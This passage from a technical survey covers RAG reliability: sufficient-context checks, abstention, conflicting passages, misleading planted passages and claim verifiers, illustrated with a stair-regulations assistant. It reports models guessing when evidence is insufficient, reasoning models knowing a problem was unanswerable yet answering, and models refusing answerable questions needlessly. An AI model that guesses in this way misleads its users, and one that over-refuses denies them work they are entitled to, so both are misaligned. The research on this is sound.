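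Self-RAG (2023) builds similar judgments into the answering model by training it to produce special markers that indicate when to retrieve and that grade both the passages and the model's own text. CRAG is easier to add to an existing system because it leaves the answering model unchanged.

Yalavarthi rebuilt CRAG from open components and tested it on 1,385 questions about obscure subjects. It answered 54.4% correctly, compared with 51.4% for a system that used the top passage without checking it. With Wikipedia searches added for the ambiguous cases, it answered 53.2% correctly. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

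For the 40 questions about people's religion, the evaluator usually scored at least one passage above the upper threshold, but the system answered only 5% correctly. Yalavarthi examined nine of the evaluator's scores and found that it relied mainly on matching names. A passage about the right person can therefore score highly without mentioning that person's religion.

### Why relevance is not sufficiency

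Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate the difference between relevant and sufficient passages with a question that asks which famous laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error code is named after. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server can't find a page is highly relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory. A sufficient passage would say that the room was at CERN.

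Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, identify three ways in which evidence can be relevant and still fall short:

- The passages can cover only part of the question. A search might return the stair width but nothing about which edition governs the project.
- They can stay on topic without offering any answer, like the opening sentence of paragraph 3.63.
- The answer can depend on facts in several passages, so a score for each passage on its own can't show whether the set is complete.

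Chen, Hua and Xiao tested how well different methods detect these gaps. They paired sufficient evidence with similar but insufficient evidence and measured how often each method scored the sufficient evidence higher, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. Across six datasets, CRAG's relevance evaluator averaged 0.632, Self-RAG's scorer 0.746, and their own method, RINSE, 0.837. RINSE adds three scores, which measure whether the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage contains a likely answer, and whether a small language model's internal state suggests that the passages are sufficient when read together.

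### The definition and measurement of sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of checking sufficiency directly. It defines context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a location.

The answer doesn't have to be true, so the trade article counts as sufficient context for "900 mm". Joren and colleagues allowed this deliberately, because a working system has to assess the context without access to the true answer. Unlike entailment, sufficiency is something a rater can judge before anyone has proposed an answer.

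If a passage says that Ali lives in Paris and the question asks which country Ali lives in, the context is insufficient because Paris could be in France or Texas. It becomes sufficient if another passage mentions that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Context that combines several facts can be sufficient, but only if it shows how they connect. Contradictory context is insufficient unless it also gives a way to choose between the answers.

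To apply the definition at scale, Joren and colleagues built an automatic rater. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to list the questions it would need to settle, answer them step by step, and label the context sufficient or insufficient. The rater agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 cases with one worked example in the prompt, and on 87% without it. An entailment model scored 82.6% even though it also received the correct answer. With only 115 cases, the uncertainty around the 93% figure runs from roughly 87% to 96%.

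They then studied how models behave when they receive retrieved passages. Abstention fell in all three of the large models for which they report rates:

| Model | Abstention without passages | Abstention with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Retrieval is supposed to make more questions answerable, so a fall in abstention isn't bad in itself. Gemini's 100% came from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, and the retrieved context was sufficient for 77.4% of those questions. The concern is that models also answered when the context was insufficient. Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the same study, report that Gemma, a smaller open model, answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when given no context and 66.1% when given insufficient context. The second figure covers only the questions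 with insufficient context, which may have been harder to begin with, so the passages may not explain the whole increase.

### Why a system should not abstain on every insufficient case

Joren and colleagues found that the leading models still answered correctly in 35–62% of the cases where the rater labelled the context insufficient, so abstaining in every such case would discard many correct answers. They attribute most of these correct answers to parametric memory. Models also guessed the answers to yes-or-no questions, supplied one missing link between facts, or picked the intended meaning of an ambiguous question. In some cases, the rater had mislabelled the context.

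The value of abstaining whenever the context is insufficient depends on the model and on L, the penalty for a wrong answer. On the 52 hand-labelled cases with insufficient context, GPT-4o answered 12 correctly and 8 incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Abstaining on all 52 would lose 12 points and avoid 8L in penalties, so it would help only if L exceeded 1.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 5 correctly and 21 incorrectly, so the same rule would help whenever L exceeded about 0.24.

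The five models tested answered only 8–23% of these deliberately difficult, hand-labelled questions correctly. Rates could be similarly low for private or recently changed documents, because parametric memory would help less. There is also reason for a building regulations assistant to be designed to reject even correct answers from parametric memory, since they come without a source.

Joren and colleagues proposed a less drastic approach that combines the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer. To estimate confidence for open models, they sampled 20 answers and asked the model five times whether each was correct. So many queries would be expensive with commercial models, so they instead asked those models for the two most likely answers and a probability for each.

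A logistic regression then predicts the probability that the answer is wrong:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁s + b₂c))

Here s is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if it isn't, c is the confidence, and the three b values come from labelled examples. Suppose they are 3, −1.5 and −4. An answer with insufficient context and a confidence of 0.95 then has a 31% chance of being wrong, and an answer with sufficient context and a confidence of 0.5 has a 38% chance. If the system abstains when the chance of error is above 35%, it will release the first answer and withhold the second. A rule based on sufficiency alone would withhold the first and release the second.

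The combined score matched or beat confidence alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require several facts, it raised accuracy among answered questions by over 10% for Gemma 27B at the strictest settings and by over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at around 70% coverage. On MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions, it did not improve accuracy for Gemma. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and the sufficiency label had a weight of zero in the regression. Joren and colleagues suggest that when most answers are wrong, confidence alone captures most of what can be predicted. A team should check that the label improves results on its own questions before running a second model to produce it.

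### What newer measurements show

The models in that study date from 2024, and later results differ. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft*, 300 of which concerned features that appeared after the corpus was frozen. The models had no source for those answers, so the right response was to admit that the information was missing. On average, they did so on 17.1% of these questions without retrieval and 56.4% with one round of retrieval.

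Joren and colleagues found the opposite effect, but their abstention rates included questions that retrieval had made answerable, while Thakur and colleagues counted only questions that nothing in the corpus could answer. Thakur and colleagues also excluded responses that wrongly denied the question's premise, such as one model's reply that copper horse armour didn't exist and would therefore give no protection.

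Retrieval can also make a model abstain too often. In *MuninAI* (2026), supplying five abstracts raised abstention from 22.6% to 74.9% for one recent Qwen model and from 4.0% to 49.8% for another. Both performed worse than they had without retrieval because they abstained when the abstracts lacked a value instead of answering from memory.

Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size or release date and how often it correctly abstained. With one round of retrieval, correct abstention rates ranged from 13.0% to 87.7%. The three commercial systems that *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested were 97–98% accurate on the questions they answered, but they declined 11.1%, 3.3% and 0.2% of questions. Designers can't predict a system's abstention rate from its accuracy, so they have to measure it separately.

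The raters have improved too, though they still make many mistakes. Chen, Hua and Xiao ran Joren and colleagues' prompt on GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model, which averaged 0.784, compared with 0.837 for RINSE. The comparison slightly favours RINSE, because yes-or-no labels often tie and each tie counts as half. GPT-6 Luna beat RINSE, 0.799 to 0.684, on questions that annotators had written about a passage that didn't answer them. The figures in Approved Document K pose the same kind of problem for the stair assistant, so a larger model might be the better rater there.

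Using RINSE as a strict gate that blocks questions before the model answers reduced both unsupported answers and answers to questions with sufficient evidence. Across 12 small and medium-sized open models, the share of questions answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1% when evidence was insufficient and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 questions had insufficient evidence, the gate would stop about 12 unsupported answers and about 70 answers to questions with sufficient evidence.

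Researchers have also started to replace the yes-or-no label. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a benchmark with five levels of evidence, and its own study covers questions for which a system should answer some parts and decline others. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026), a model estimates the probability that it has enough information to answer correctly. The researchers trained this estimate to match how often the model succeeded. The estimate is useful for deciding whether to search again, but the model can also succeed by using parametric memory. A high estimate therefore doesn't show that the passages support the answer, and an assistant that must cite its sources still needs to check this separately.

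### Searching again

CRAG could search the web when the retrieved passages were poor, but it followed a fixed procedure. Its successors let a model decide when to search, what to search for and whether to continue, an approach known as agentic retrieval. *APEX-Searcher* (2026) describes one branch of this work, including Search-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to train models to search over several rounds.

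Google's version applies the idea of sufficient context directly. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a component that compares the question with the retrieved passages and a rough draft, then identifies what is missing. In one example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergies, but the first search finds nothing about allergies. The component reports the gap, and another rewrites the query to look for "rashes" or "adverse events". The system correctly answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step test questions while choosing among four document collections.

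That result measures only success at finding answers. When the corpus contains no answer, extra searching may make models less likely to abstain. In the *Minecraft* experiment, Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of retrieval. Correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. After the first search, one model correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube. It then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes, and answered from that.

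Retrieving more text may be one reason models fail to abstain when they should. In a subset of 11 models, retrieving ten passages at once instead of five lowered correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7%. Combining query rewriting with reranking lowered correct abstention in all 12 models tested.

A team can let the system search again, but should limit when and how often it does so. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes a system for a scientific facility that searches again if less than half of the retrieved evidence is supported, and stops after two extra rounds. If the new passages still don't answer the question, the system should tell the user what it couldn't find.

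### Conflicts between passages

A set of passages can contain an answer and also contradict it, and models are poor at noticing this on their own. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites evidence that small changes to numbers mislead models more reliably than implausible changes do, and therefore recommends a separate step to detect conflicts. In the stair example, 900 mm and 1100 mm are both believable widths, so a model could use either without noticing the conflict.

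The usual method is to compare passages in pairs with an NLI model, which predicts whether one contradicts the other. This works better on short pieces of text than on whole documents. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of passages, so the 20 chunks in He's configuration would make 190 pairs. Pairwise checks can also miss conflicts that appear only after combining several facts, which *MAGIC* (2025) was designed to test.

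*ConflictRAG* (2026) points out that a system that answers from only the top-ranked passage never encounters a conflict. But if that passage is the trade article, the user gets the outdated width without a warning. Another option is to remove contradictory passages and answer from a consistent subset, but this could remove the current regulation if two old articles agree with each other.

*EviBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about products, gives a more careful rule. A system should treat sources as conflicting only if they disagree about the same fact, product and specification, and nothing available settles the disagreement. It should then abstain and cite both. Differences on other points don't matter if the remaining evidence answers the question.

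Under this rule, the 1200 mm in Approved Document K doesn't conflict with paragraph 3.63, because it applies to a different kind of building. The trade article's 900 mm concerns the same kind of stair, but it measures the width between handrails, and the date register shows that the newer paragraph governs a new application. The assistant can therefore answer "1100 mm between walls". If the register had no dates for either source, the assistant should show the architect both figures and explain where each is measured. The conflict check gives no warning when the search returns only the trade article. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* cites research which found that instructions to abstain are also unreliable against a single misleading passage.

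## Instructing and training the model itself to abstain

Besides checking sources and passages to control what reaches the model, a designer can instruct the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, or train it on examples where abstaining is the right response. The instruction takes one line of text. In the small models described below, it worked almost perfectly when the evidence was missing but poorly when a passage was false.

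### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students sitting an exam that gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random has about a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while a model that replies "I don't know" has none. They prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. In the cost rule, an accuracy test sets L, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 0, so the threshold for answering is also 0.

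Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might still rank it below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better on average whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got over three quarters wrong, yet it slightly beat GPT-5-mini on accuracy. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it abstained more. Developers use scores like these to choose training data and methods, so they can unintentionally select for guessing.

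Some guessing starts in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to invent at least 20% of birthdays. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, hallucinations are still avoidable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

The proof concerns an ideal test-taker, so it doesn't show how much of the guessing in real models comes from scoring. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence in *AbstentionBench*. They tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention improved in most situations as the models learned from example responses and human preferences. It got worse after a later stage of reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics and instruction following,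 that rewarded verifiably correct responses.

### What training on refusals costs

To train a model to abstain, developers can collect questions that it can't answer reliably and make "I don't know" the target response. The model must learn to recognize signs that it lacks an answer, and those signs are imperfect. If the training makes it decline 100 questions, 30 of which it would have answered correctly, it gives 70 fewer wrong answers and 30 fewer correct ones. With L = 1, this is a gain of 40 points, but on an accuracy leaderboard it is a loss of 30.

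The same trade-off occurs without training. Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced errors, but it also reduced the number of correct answers.

Models that answer from passages show a similar trade-off. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested over 30 models and found a negative correlation (−0.78) between needless refusals and failures to refuse. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it refused over 60% of the answerable questions. Those questions contained slight flaws that a competent model should be able to answer despite, so its refusal rate on ordinary questions may be lower.

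Muhamed and colleagues also compared two training methods in the OLMo 2 family of open models. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example responses, while direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches it to favour the better of two responses. The DPO versions refused correctly more often at every size. The improvement was largest, 3.4-fold, at 7 billion parameters, the only size at which the DPO version answered fewer questions correctly. The best OLMo model refused correctly only 19.3% of the time. The comparison did not test training aimed specifically at refusals, which might achieve much more.

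The mix of training examples also affects abstention. Supervised fine-tuning made Tülu worse at abstaining when the context lacked a key detail, the case most like an insufficient passage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few examples of this kind. A team that trains its own model should therefore include on-topic passages that lack the answer, along with similar passages that contain it, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse whenever a text looks difficult.

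### The same questions with four kinds of evidence

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested whether small models can distinguish missing evidence from false evidence. The benchmark, GRAB-RAG, presents the same questions with four different sets of five passages:

- Supportive: all five come from the passages that contain the answer, with repeats if there are too few.
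- Degraded: three contain the answer, and two are passages that ranked highly in the search but don't.
- Missing: none of the five contains the answer.
- Misleading: one passage has its correct answer replaced with a plausible wrong one, and the other four contain no answer.

One misleading passage, for example, names Anne Archer instead of the singer Tami Lynn. The model should answer in the first two conditions and abstain in the last two. The questions stay the same, so any change in abstention comes from the passages.

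Setiawan took 500 questions from real web searches (the Natural Questions dataset) and 500 from HotpotQA, and could make a clean substitution for 532 of the 1,000. He tested Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) without extra training, each under five policies. The table shows the share of questions answered, averaged over the three models and two datasets. A good policy has low numbers in the first two columns and high numbers in the last two.

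| Policy | Missing | Misleading | Supportive | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Instruction to abstain | Under 1% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 79.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning about sufficiency | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 76.0% |
| Instruction and comparison with memory | Under 1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 32.9% |
| Instruction and NLI check | Under 1% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 41.3% |

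With the instruction, every model answered at most 1% of questions on either dataset when the evidence was missing. A single false passage raised the average share answered to 41.6%, ranging from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on the web-search questions. The models repeated the planted error in 63% of these answers and gave the correct answer in only 3%. They did better on HotpotQA, possibly because a substitution there often breaks the chain of facts needed for the answer and leaves a visible inconsistency.

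Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient lowered the rate to only 37.8%. It also made them abstain more often when the answer was available. Among questions a model had answered correctly with supportive passages, abstention on degraded passages rose from 8.7% to 11.5%.

When the passages were supportive, the simple instruction turned 378 answers into abstentions, including 173 that had been correct and 205 that had been wrong. On those passages alone, the instruction is worthwhile if L is above about 0.84. The grading was strict, however, and 134 of the answers marked wrong were near misses. If those count as correct, L has to be above about 4.3.

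The models were following the instruction when they used the false passage. It told them to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information, and the altered passage contained enough for a definite answer. Setiawan's conclusion that prompting alone can't solve the problem goes further than the experiment supports, because every prompt that included passages told the model to use only the context, and none asked it to consider whether a passage might be false. Earlier research that Setiawan cites found that sceptical prompts helped more capable models resist planted text. In this experiment, though, a sceptical model would have had to rely mostly on its own memory, because none of the other four passages contained the correct answer.

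The near-perfect results with missing evidence may not carry over to other systems either, because every prompt, even the one without an instruction to abstain, required a decision field set to "answer" or "abstain". This gave every model an explicit option to decline. In the study by Joren and colleagues, by contrast, the small model Gemma usually answered wrongly when the context was insufficient. A decision field is still worth copying because it lets code detect an abstention without interpreting the reply's wording.

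Setiawan tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so these rates may not apply to frontier models. Other research cited in the paper found that leading models from 2023 readily followed coherent false passages, but didn't measure whether they would abstain if given the option.

### Comparing the answer with the model's memory

The last two policies in the table add a second step in which the model answers the same question without any passages. If the model abstains or reports a confidence below 50 out of 100, the system keeps its original answer. Otherwise, it runs one of two checks:

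- The memory comparison measures how many words the two answers share and abstains if the overlap is too low.
- The NLI check tests each passage against the claim that the answer from memory is correct. If any passage contradicts that claim, the system abstains.

The memory comparison cut answers based on misleading evidence to 13.3%, but it also cut answers on supportive evidence from 79.3% to 33.4%. It discarded about half of the models' previously correct answers. The NLI check was about as effective against misleading passages and discarded 31% of those correct answers.

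The check discarded so many correct answers partly because the models' memories were poor. Without passages, they answered only 12% of the 532 questions correctly, yet they reported an average confidence of about 91 out of 100 when they answered from memory. When memory and passage disagreed, therefore, the passage was often right and memory wrong. To confirm this, Setiawan reran the NLI check for Llama on the web-search questions, replacing the answer from memory with the true answer. The share of correct answers lost on supportive evidence fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while protection against misleading passages stayed about the same. With degraded passages, the check still discarded 58.3% of correct answers, so poor memory doesn't explain all the losses. A deployed system couldn't use this version of the check because it wouldn't have the true answer.

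Both checks can fail to catch a false passage. If the model's memory contains the same error as the passage, the NLI check finds no contradiction. Llama still answered about 15 of the misleading web-search questions under this check, and none of those answers was correct. The checks also do nothing when the model has no answer from memory. Phi abstained on 95% of HotpotQA questions without passages, so its answer rate on misleading evidence fell only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

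Comparison with the model's memory could make the stair assistant's answers worse. A model trained before the September 2026 amendment might have learned the old width of 900 mm. If the search returned the outdated trade article, the passage would match the model's memory, and the wrong answer would pass. If the search returned paragraph 3.63, the draft would give the correct width of 1100 mm, but this would conflict with the model's memory, and the system would withhold the answer. The check is therefore least suitable for recently changed facts, which are one of the main reasons to use retrieval.

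Even when memory is up to date, the value of these checks depends on how common misleading passages are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions come with a misleading passage and the other 950 with supportive ones. At the rates in the table, adding the memory comparison to the instruction would stop about 14 answers based on misleading passages and about 436 based on supportive ones. The NLI check would also stop about 14 answers based on misleading passages, but only about 234 based on supportive ones. Some of the lost answers would have been wrong anyway, but few teams would accept losing so many to stop about 14. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools and doesn't recommend deploying them.

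### Benchmarks with and without passages

RefusalBench and AbstentionBench cover larger models and other reasons to abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, introduces a fourth benchmark, which tests memory alone. These differences matter because a model can be good at recognising gaps in its own knowledge and still trust a bad passage.

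| Benchmark | Are passages supplied? | When the model should abstain | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAB-RAG | Yes, five per question | The answer is missing or a passage is false | Small open models |
| RefusalBench | Yes, from one or several documents | The question or passages contain a serious flaw | Over 30, up to the frontier models of 2025 |
| AbstentionBench | In some of its 20 datasets | The question has no definite answer, or the model lacks what it needs | 20, mostly from 2024 and early 2025 |
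| AA-Omniscience | No | The model doesn't know the answer | Current models, with continuing updates |

Muhamed and colleagues built RefusalBench by taking questions that models could answer and introducing flaws such as contradictions, missing facts and false premises. Claude 4 Sonnet did best on questions with a single document, refusing correctly in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. On questions with several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and even the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%.

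In these scores, a refusal counts as correct only if the model also identifies the right reason. Models often gave "missing information" as the reason when the real problem was something else, such as an ambiguous question. Such a mistake could make the stair assistant search again when it should ask the architect for the application date. If a system responds to every refusal in the same way, the scores understate its performance. Unlike GRAB-RAG, RefusalBench uses flaws that are visible in the question or the text, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can resist a single false passage with no visible flaw.

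AbstentionBench contains over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some of its datasets include text with the questions (SQuAD 2.0 supplies paragraphs that may lack the answer), while others contain only questions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. They also found that two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, abstained correctly 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Giving the reasoning models more room to reason generally made their answers more accurate but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

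The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which reasoning models recognised internally that a problem was unsolvable but didn't say so. Both findings fit the argument that training rewards answering, since these models had some of the information they needed to abstain. In RefusalBench, giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of extra reasoning raised its rate of correct refusals by less than one percentage point, so more reasoning won't necessarily make a system more cautious.

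A more detailed instruction may be a better first step. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing situations in which a model shouldn't answer. It increased abstention in both standard and reasoning models without significantly raising the share of abstentions that were unnecessary. For the stair assistant, such a prompt could list a missing application date, figures for another type of building, and text without an edition.

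AA-Omniscience provides the most recent results, but it only tests answers from memory. It prompts models to answer only if they are confident. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, which is the cost rule with L = 1. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question.

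Scores rose quickly after that. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists later results on the original benchmark, where GPT-6 Astra led with 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Much of the improvement came from more correct answers. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of questions correctly, while Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% correctly. Their net scores imply that they answered about 31% and 24% incorrectly, respectively. But among the questions that each model failed to answer correctly, the share with a wrong answer rose from about 49% to about 73%. The newer model's remaining questions were probably harder, so this doesn't prove that it was worse at identifying questions it couldn't answer correctly.

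In October 2026, the company released a new version without the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and answers 79% of questions correctly. These figures imply that it answers about 12% incorrectly, a little over half of the questions it doesn't get right. The company calls this share the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. Like strict accuracy, this measure doesn't penalize needless refusals.

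A low rate would help the stair assistant when its search finds nothing relevant, because the model would be less likely to invent a width. But we could infer little from it about how the model would respond to the outdated trade article.

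## Verifying the drafted answer against the evidence

Once the model has written a draft, a verifier can compare it with the retrieved passages before the user sees it. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Split the draft into claims that each state one fact.
2. Pair each claim with the passages most likely to confirm or contradict it.
3. Score each pair for support, contradiction or neither.
4. Combine the scores into a verdict on the answer.
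5. Release the answer, repair it or withhold it.

Refusals can go through the same check, because a reply that the passages contain no answer is itself a claim about the passages. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that its passages didn't settle the cost, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A language-model judge found nothing wrong in three runs when it saw only the reply, but flagged the reply after reading the passages. A verifier can therefore catch some needless refusals if the designer sends refusals through it.

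### Splitting the draft into claims

A verifier can accept a sentence that states several facts when the evidence supports only some of them. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this problem in its error analysis of one system. If the stair assistant writes that the minimum width is 1100 mm and that inspectors tolerate 1050 mm, paragraph 3.63 supports only the first claim, but a verifier could pass the whole sentence. If the sentence is split into two claims, the one about inspectors needs its own support.

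Each claim must also make sense by itself. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) discarded about 42% of the examples they collected from 14 fact-checking benchmarks because a model judged the statements ambiguous or impossible to verify. One read "This is not considered overpopulation", with nothing to show what "this" meant. A splitter should therefore replace pronouns with the things they refer to. Asking a language model to fix a bad split doesn't always help, because the model can create new compound claims while resolving old ones (*CREDENCE*, 2026).

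Splitting also works best when each claim gets its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, broke 399 rumours from breaking news into 1,169 smaller claims and had people mark the evidence for each one. A model judged the rumours more accurately when each smaller claim appeared beside its own evidence. Repeating all the evidence after every claim did not help and often made the results worse. When the verdicts on the smaller claims were unreliable, abstaining on the doubtful ones harmed the final verdict less than guessing did.

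A verifier can work with a small part of the source if that part is relevant to the claim. When Kumar and colleagues showed a judge only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source, it kept 98% of its recall, the share of real errors it found. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a more cautious design that screens each claim against short chunks and then rechecks it against the full text.

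### Combining the scores

A passage that neither supports nor contradicts a claim must not count as support. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a faithfulness score that penalises only contradictions. A model given no passages scored 0.978, higher than any system with retrieval, because its answers had nothing to contradict.

Combining scores from several passages is harder. Suppose the stair assistant can also search the architect's project files, and the architect asks how wide the common stair must be in a block called Harbour House. The answer takes two steps. A project file gives the top storey's height as 20 metres, and paragraph 3.63 gives a width of 1100 mm for buildings with a storey at 18 metres or higher. The search returns five passages, and an entailment model scores each one against the draft. The scores in the table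 are invented.

| Case | Draft | Scores of the five passages | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both passages found | 1100 mm | Support: 0.90, 0.70, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Project file missing | 1100 mm | Support: 0.90, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Both passages found | 900 mm | Contradiction: 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.20 |

Taking the highest score gives the same result with or without the project file. Paragraph 3.63 scores just as high without the building's height, so the assistant would release "1100 mm" even if Harbour House were only 12 metres tall and the rule didn't apply.

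Averaging fails on the wrong draft. Four of the passages contain nothing about 900 mm, and if each scores 0.96 for "neither", the average for "neither" is about 0.78, compared with 0.20 for contradiction. The assistant would then treat the evidence as missing and might search again, although it already has a paragraph that contradicts the draft. Averaging also lowers the support score for the complete evidence to only 0.33, so a threshold low enough to accept it is not far above the 0.20 of the incomplete evidence.

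Splitting the draft into claims is one way around this. The assistant could check separately that the top storey is at 18 metres or higher and that common stairs in such buildings must be 1100 mm wide. It would score each claim against its best passage and use the lower score. With the project file missing, the height claim would fail. But if the draft states only the final width, the splitter has to supply the unstated step.

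Some recent systems still use the highest score. Rehman and Yeh's system for multi-step questions scores a claim by its best passage, multiplying the passage's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim. This measures similarity, not entailment, so a passage that contradicts the claim in similar words could also score highly.

### SURE-RAG

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, designed a verifier that judges the passages as a set. A small language model, DeBERTa, first gives each pair of claim and passage a probability of support, contradiction and neither. Software then summarises these probabilities in four groups of features:

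- Coverage measures whether the passages support the answer's central claims.
- Relation strength records the highest support, the highest contradiction and the average for "neither".
- Uncertainty measures how undecided the probabilities are, how much the passages disagree, and whether some support the answer while others contradict it.
- Retrieval, which is optional, measures how uncertain the search was.

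A logistic regression uses these features to label the answer supported, refuted or insufficiently supported. The system then calculates a selective score:

score = P(supported) − β × u

The term u combines the signs of uncertainty, including any gap in coverage, and β sets their weight. The system answers only if the label is "supported" and the score reaches a threshold. For example, with a probability of 0.80, u at 0.30 and β at 0.5, the score is 0.65, so the system would abstain at a threshold of 0.70. Qiu and colleagues chose β and the threshold on examples separate from the test set.

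The benchmark has 4,026 examples built from 900 groups of HotpotQA questions. Each example has five passages and falls under one of five conditions. In four of them, the evidence is complete, lacks a necessary fact, covers the topic without establishing the answer, or is irrelevant. In the fifth, the evidence is unchanged but the answer contains a swapped name, a changed number or a similar error. About 73% of the 20,130 claim-passage pairs are neutral, which helps explain why averaging works poorly.

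The table shows each method's macro-F1, which is the average of its F1 scores on the three labels. The F1 score for a label combines the share of the method's predictions of that label that are correct with the share of the label's true cases that the method finds.

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Highest passage score | 0.5948 |
| Average passage score | 0.6516 |
| GPT-4o as a judge (438 examples) | 0.7284 |
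| SURE-RAG without the retrieval feature | 0.8370 |
| One model reading all passages together | 0.8888 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.8951 |
| SURE-RAG, calibrated | 0.9075 |

The two simplest methods failed much as they do in the Harbour House example. Taking the highest score was worse than averaging at identifying supported answers (F1 of 0.32 versus 0.54) but better at identifying refuted ones (0.79 versus 0.73).

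SURE-RAG beats the model that reads all passages together, but falls behind it without the retrieval feature, which in this benchmark comes from information about how the examples were built. Replacing that feature with scores from an ordinary keyword search gave 0.8347, so the benefit may not carry over to a real system. Removing the features for coverage, disagreement or conflict one at a time barely changed the result. SURE-RAG is still easier to inspect than the model that reads all passages together, because a developer can see which passage contributed which score, but on this evidence a team that cares only about accuracy might do better with that model.

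Qiu and colleagues also report risk, which here means the share of released answers that the evidence doesn't support.

| Coverage | Highest passage score | Average passage score | SURE-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31.8% | 25.9% | 16.4% |
| 50% | 40.5% | 37.8% | 36.0% |
| 70% | 53.4% | 53.5% | 54.6% |

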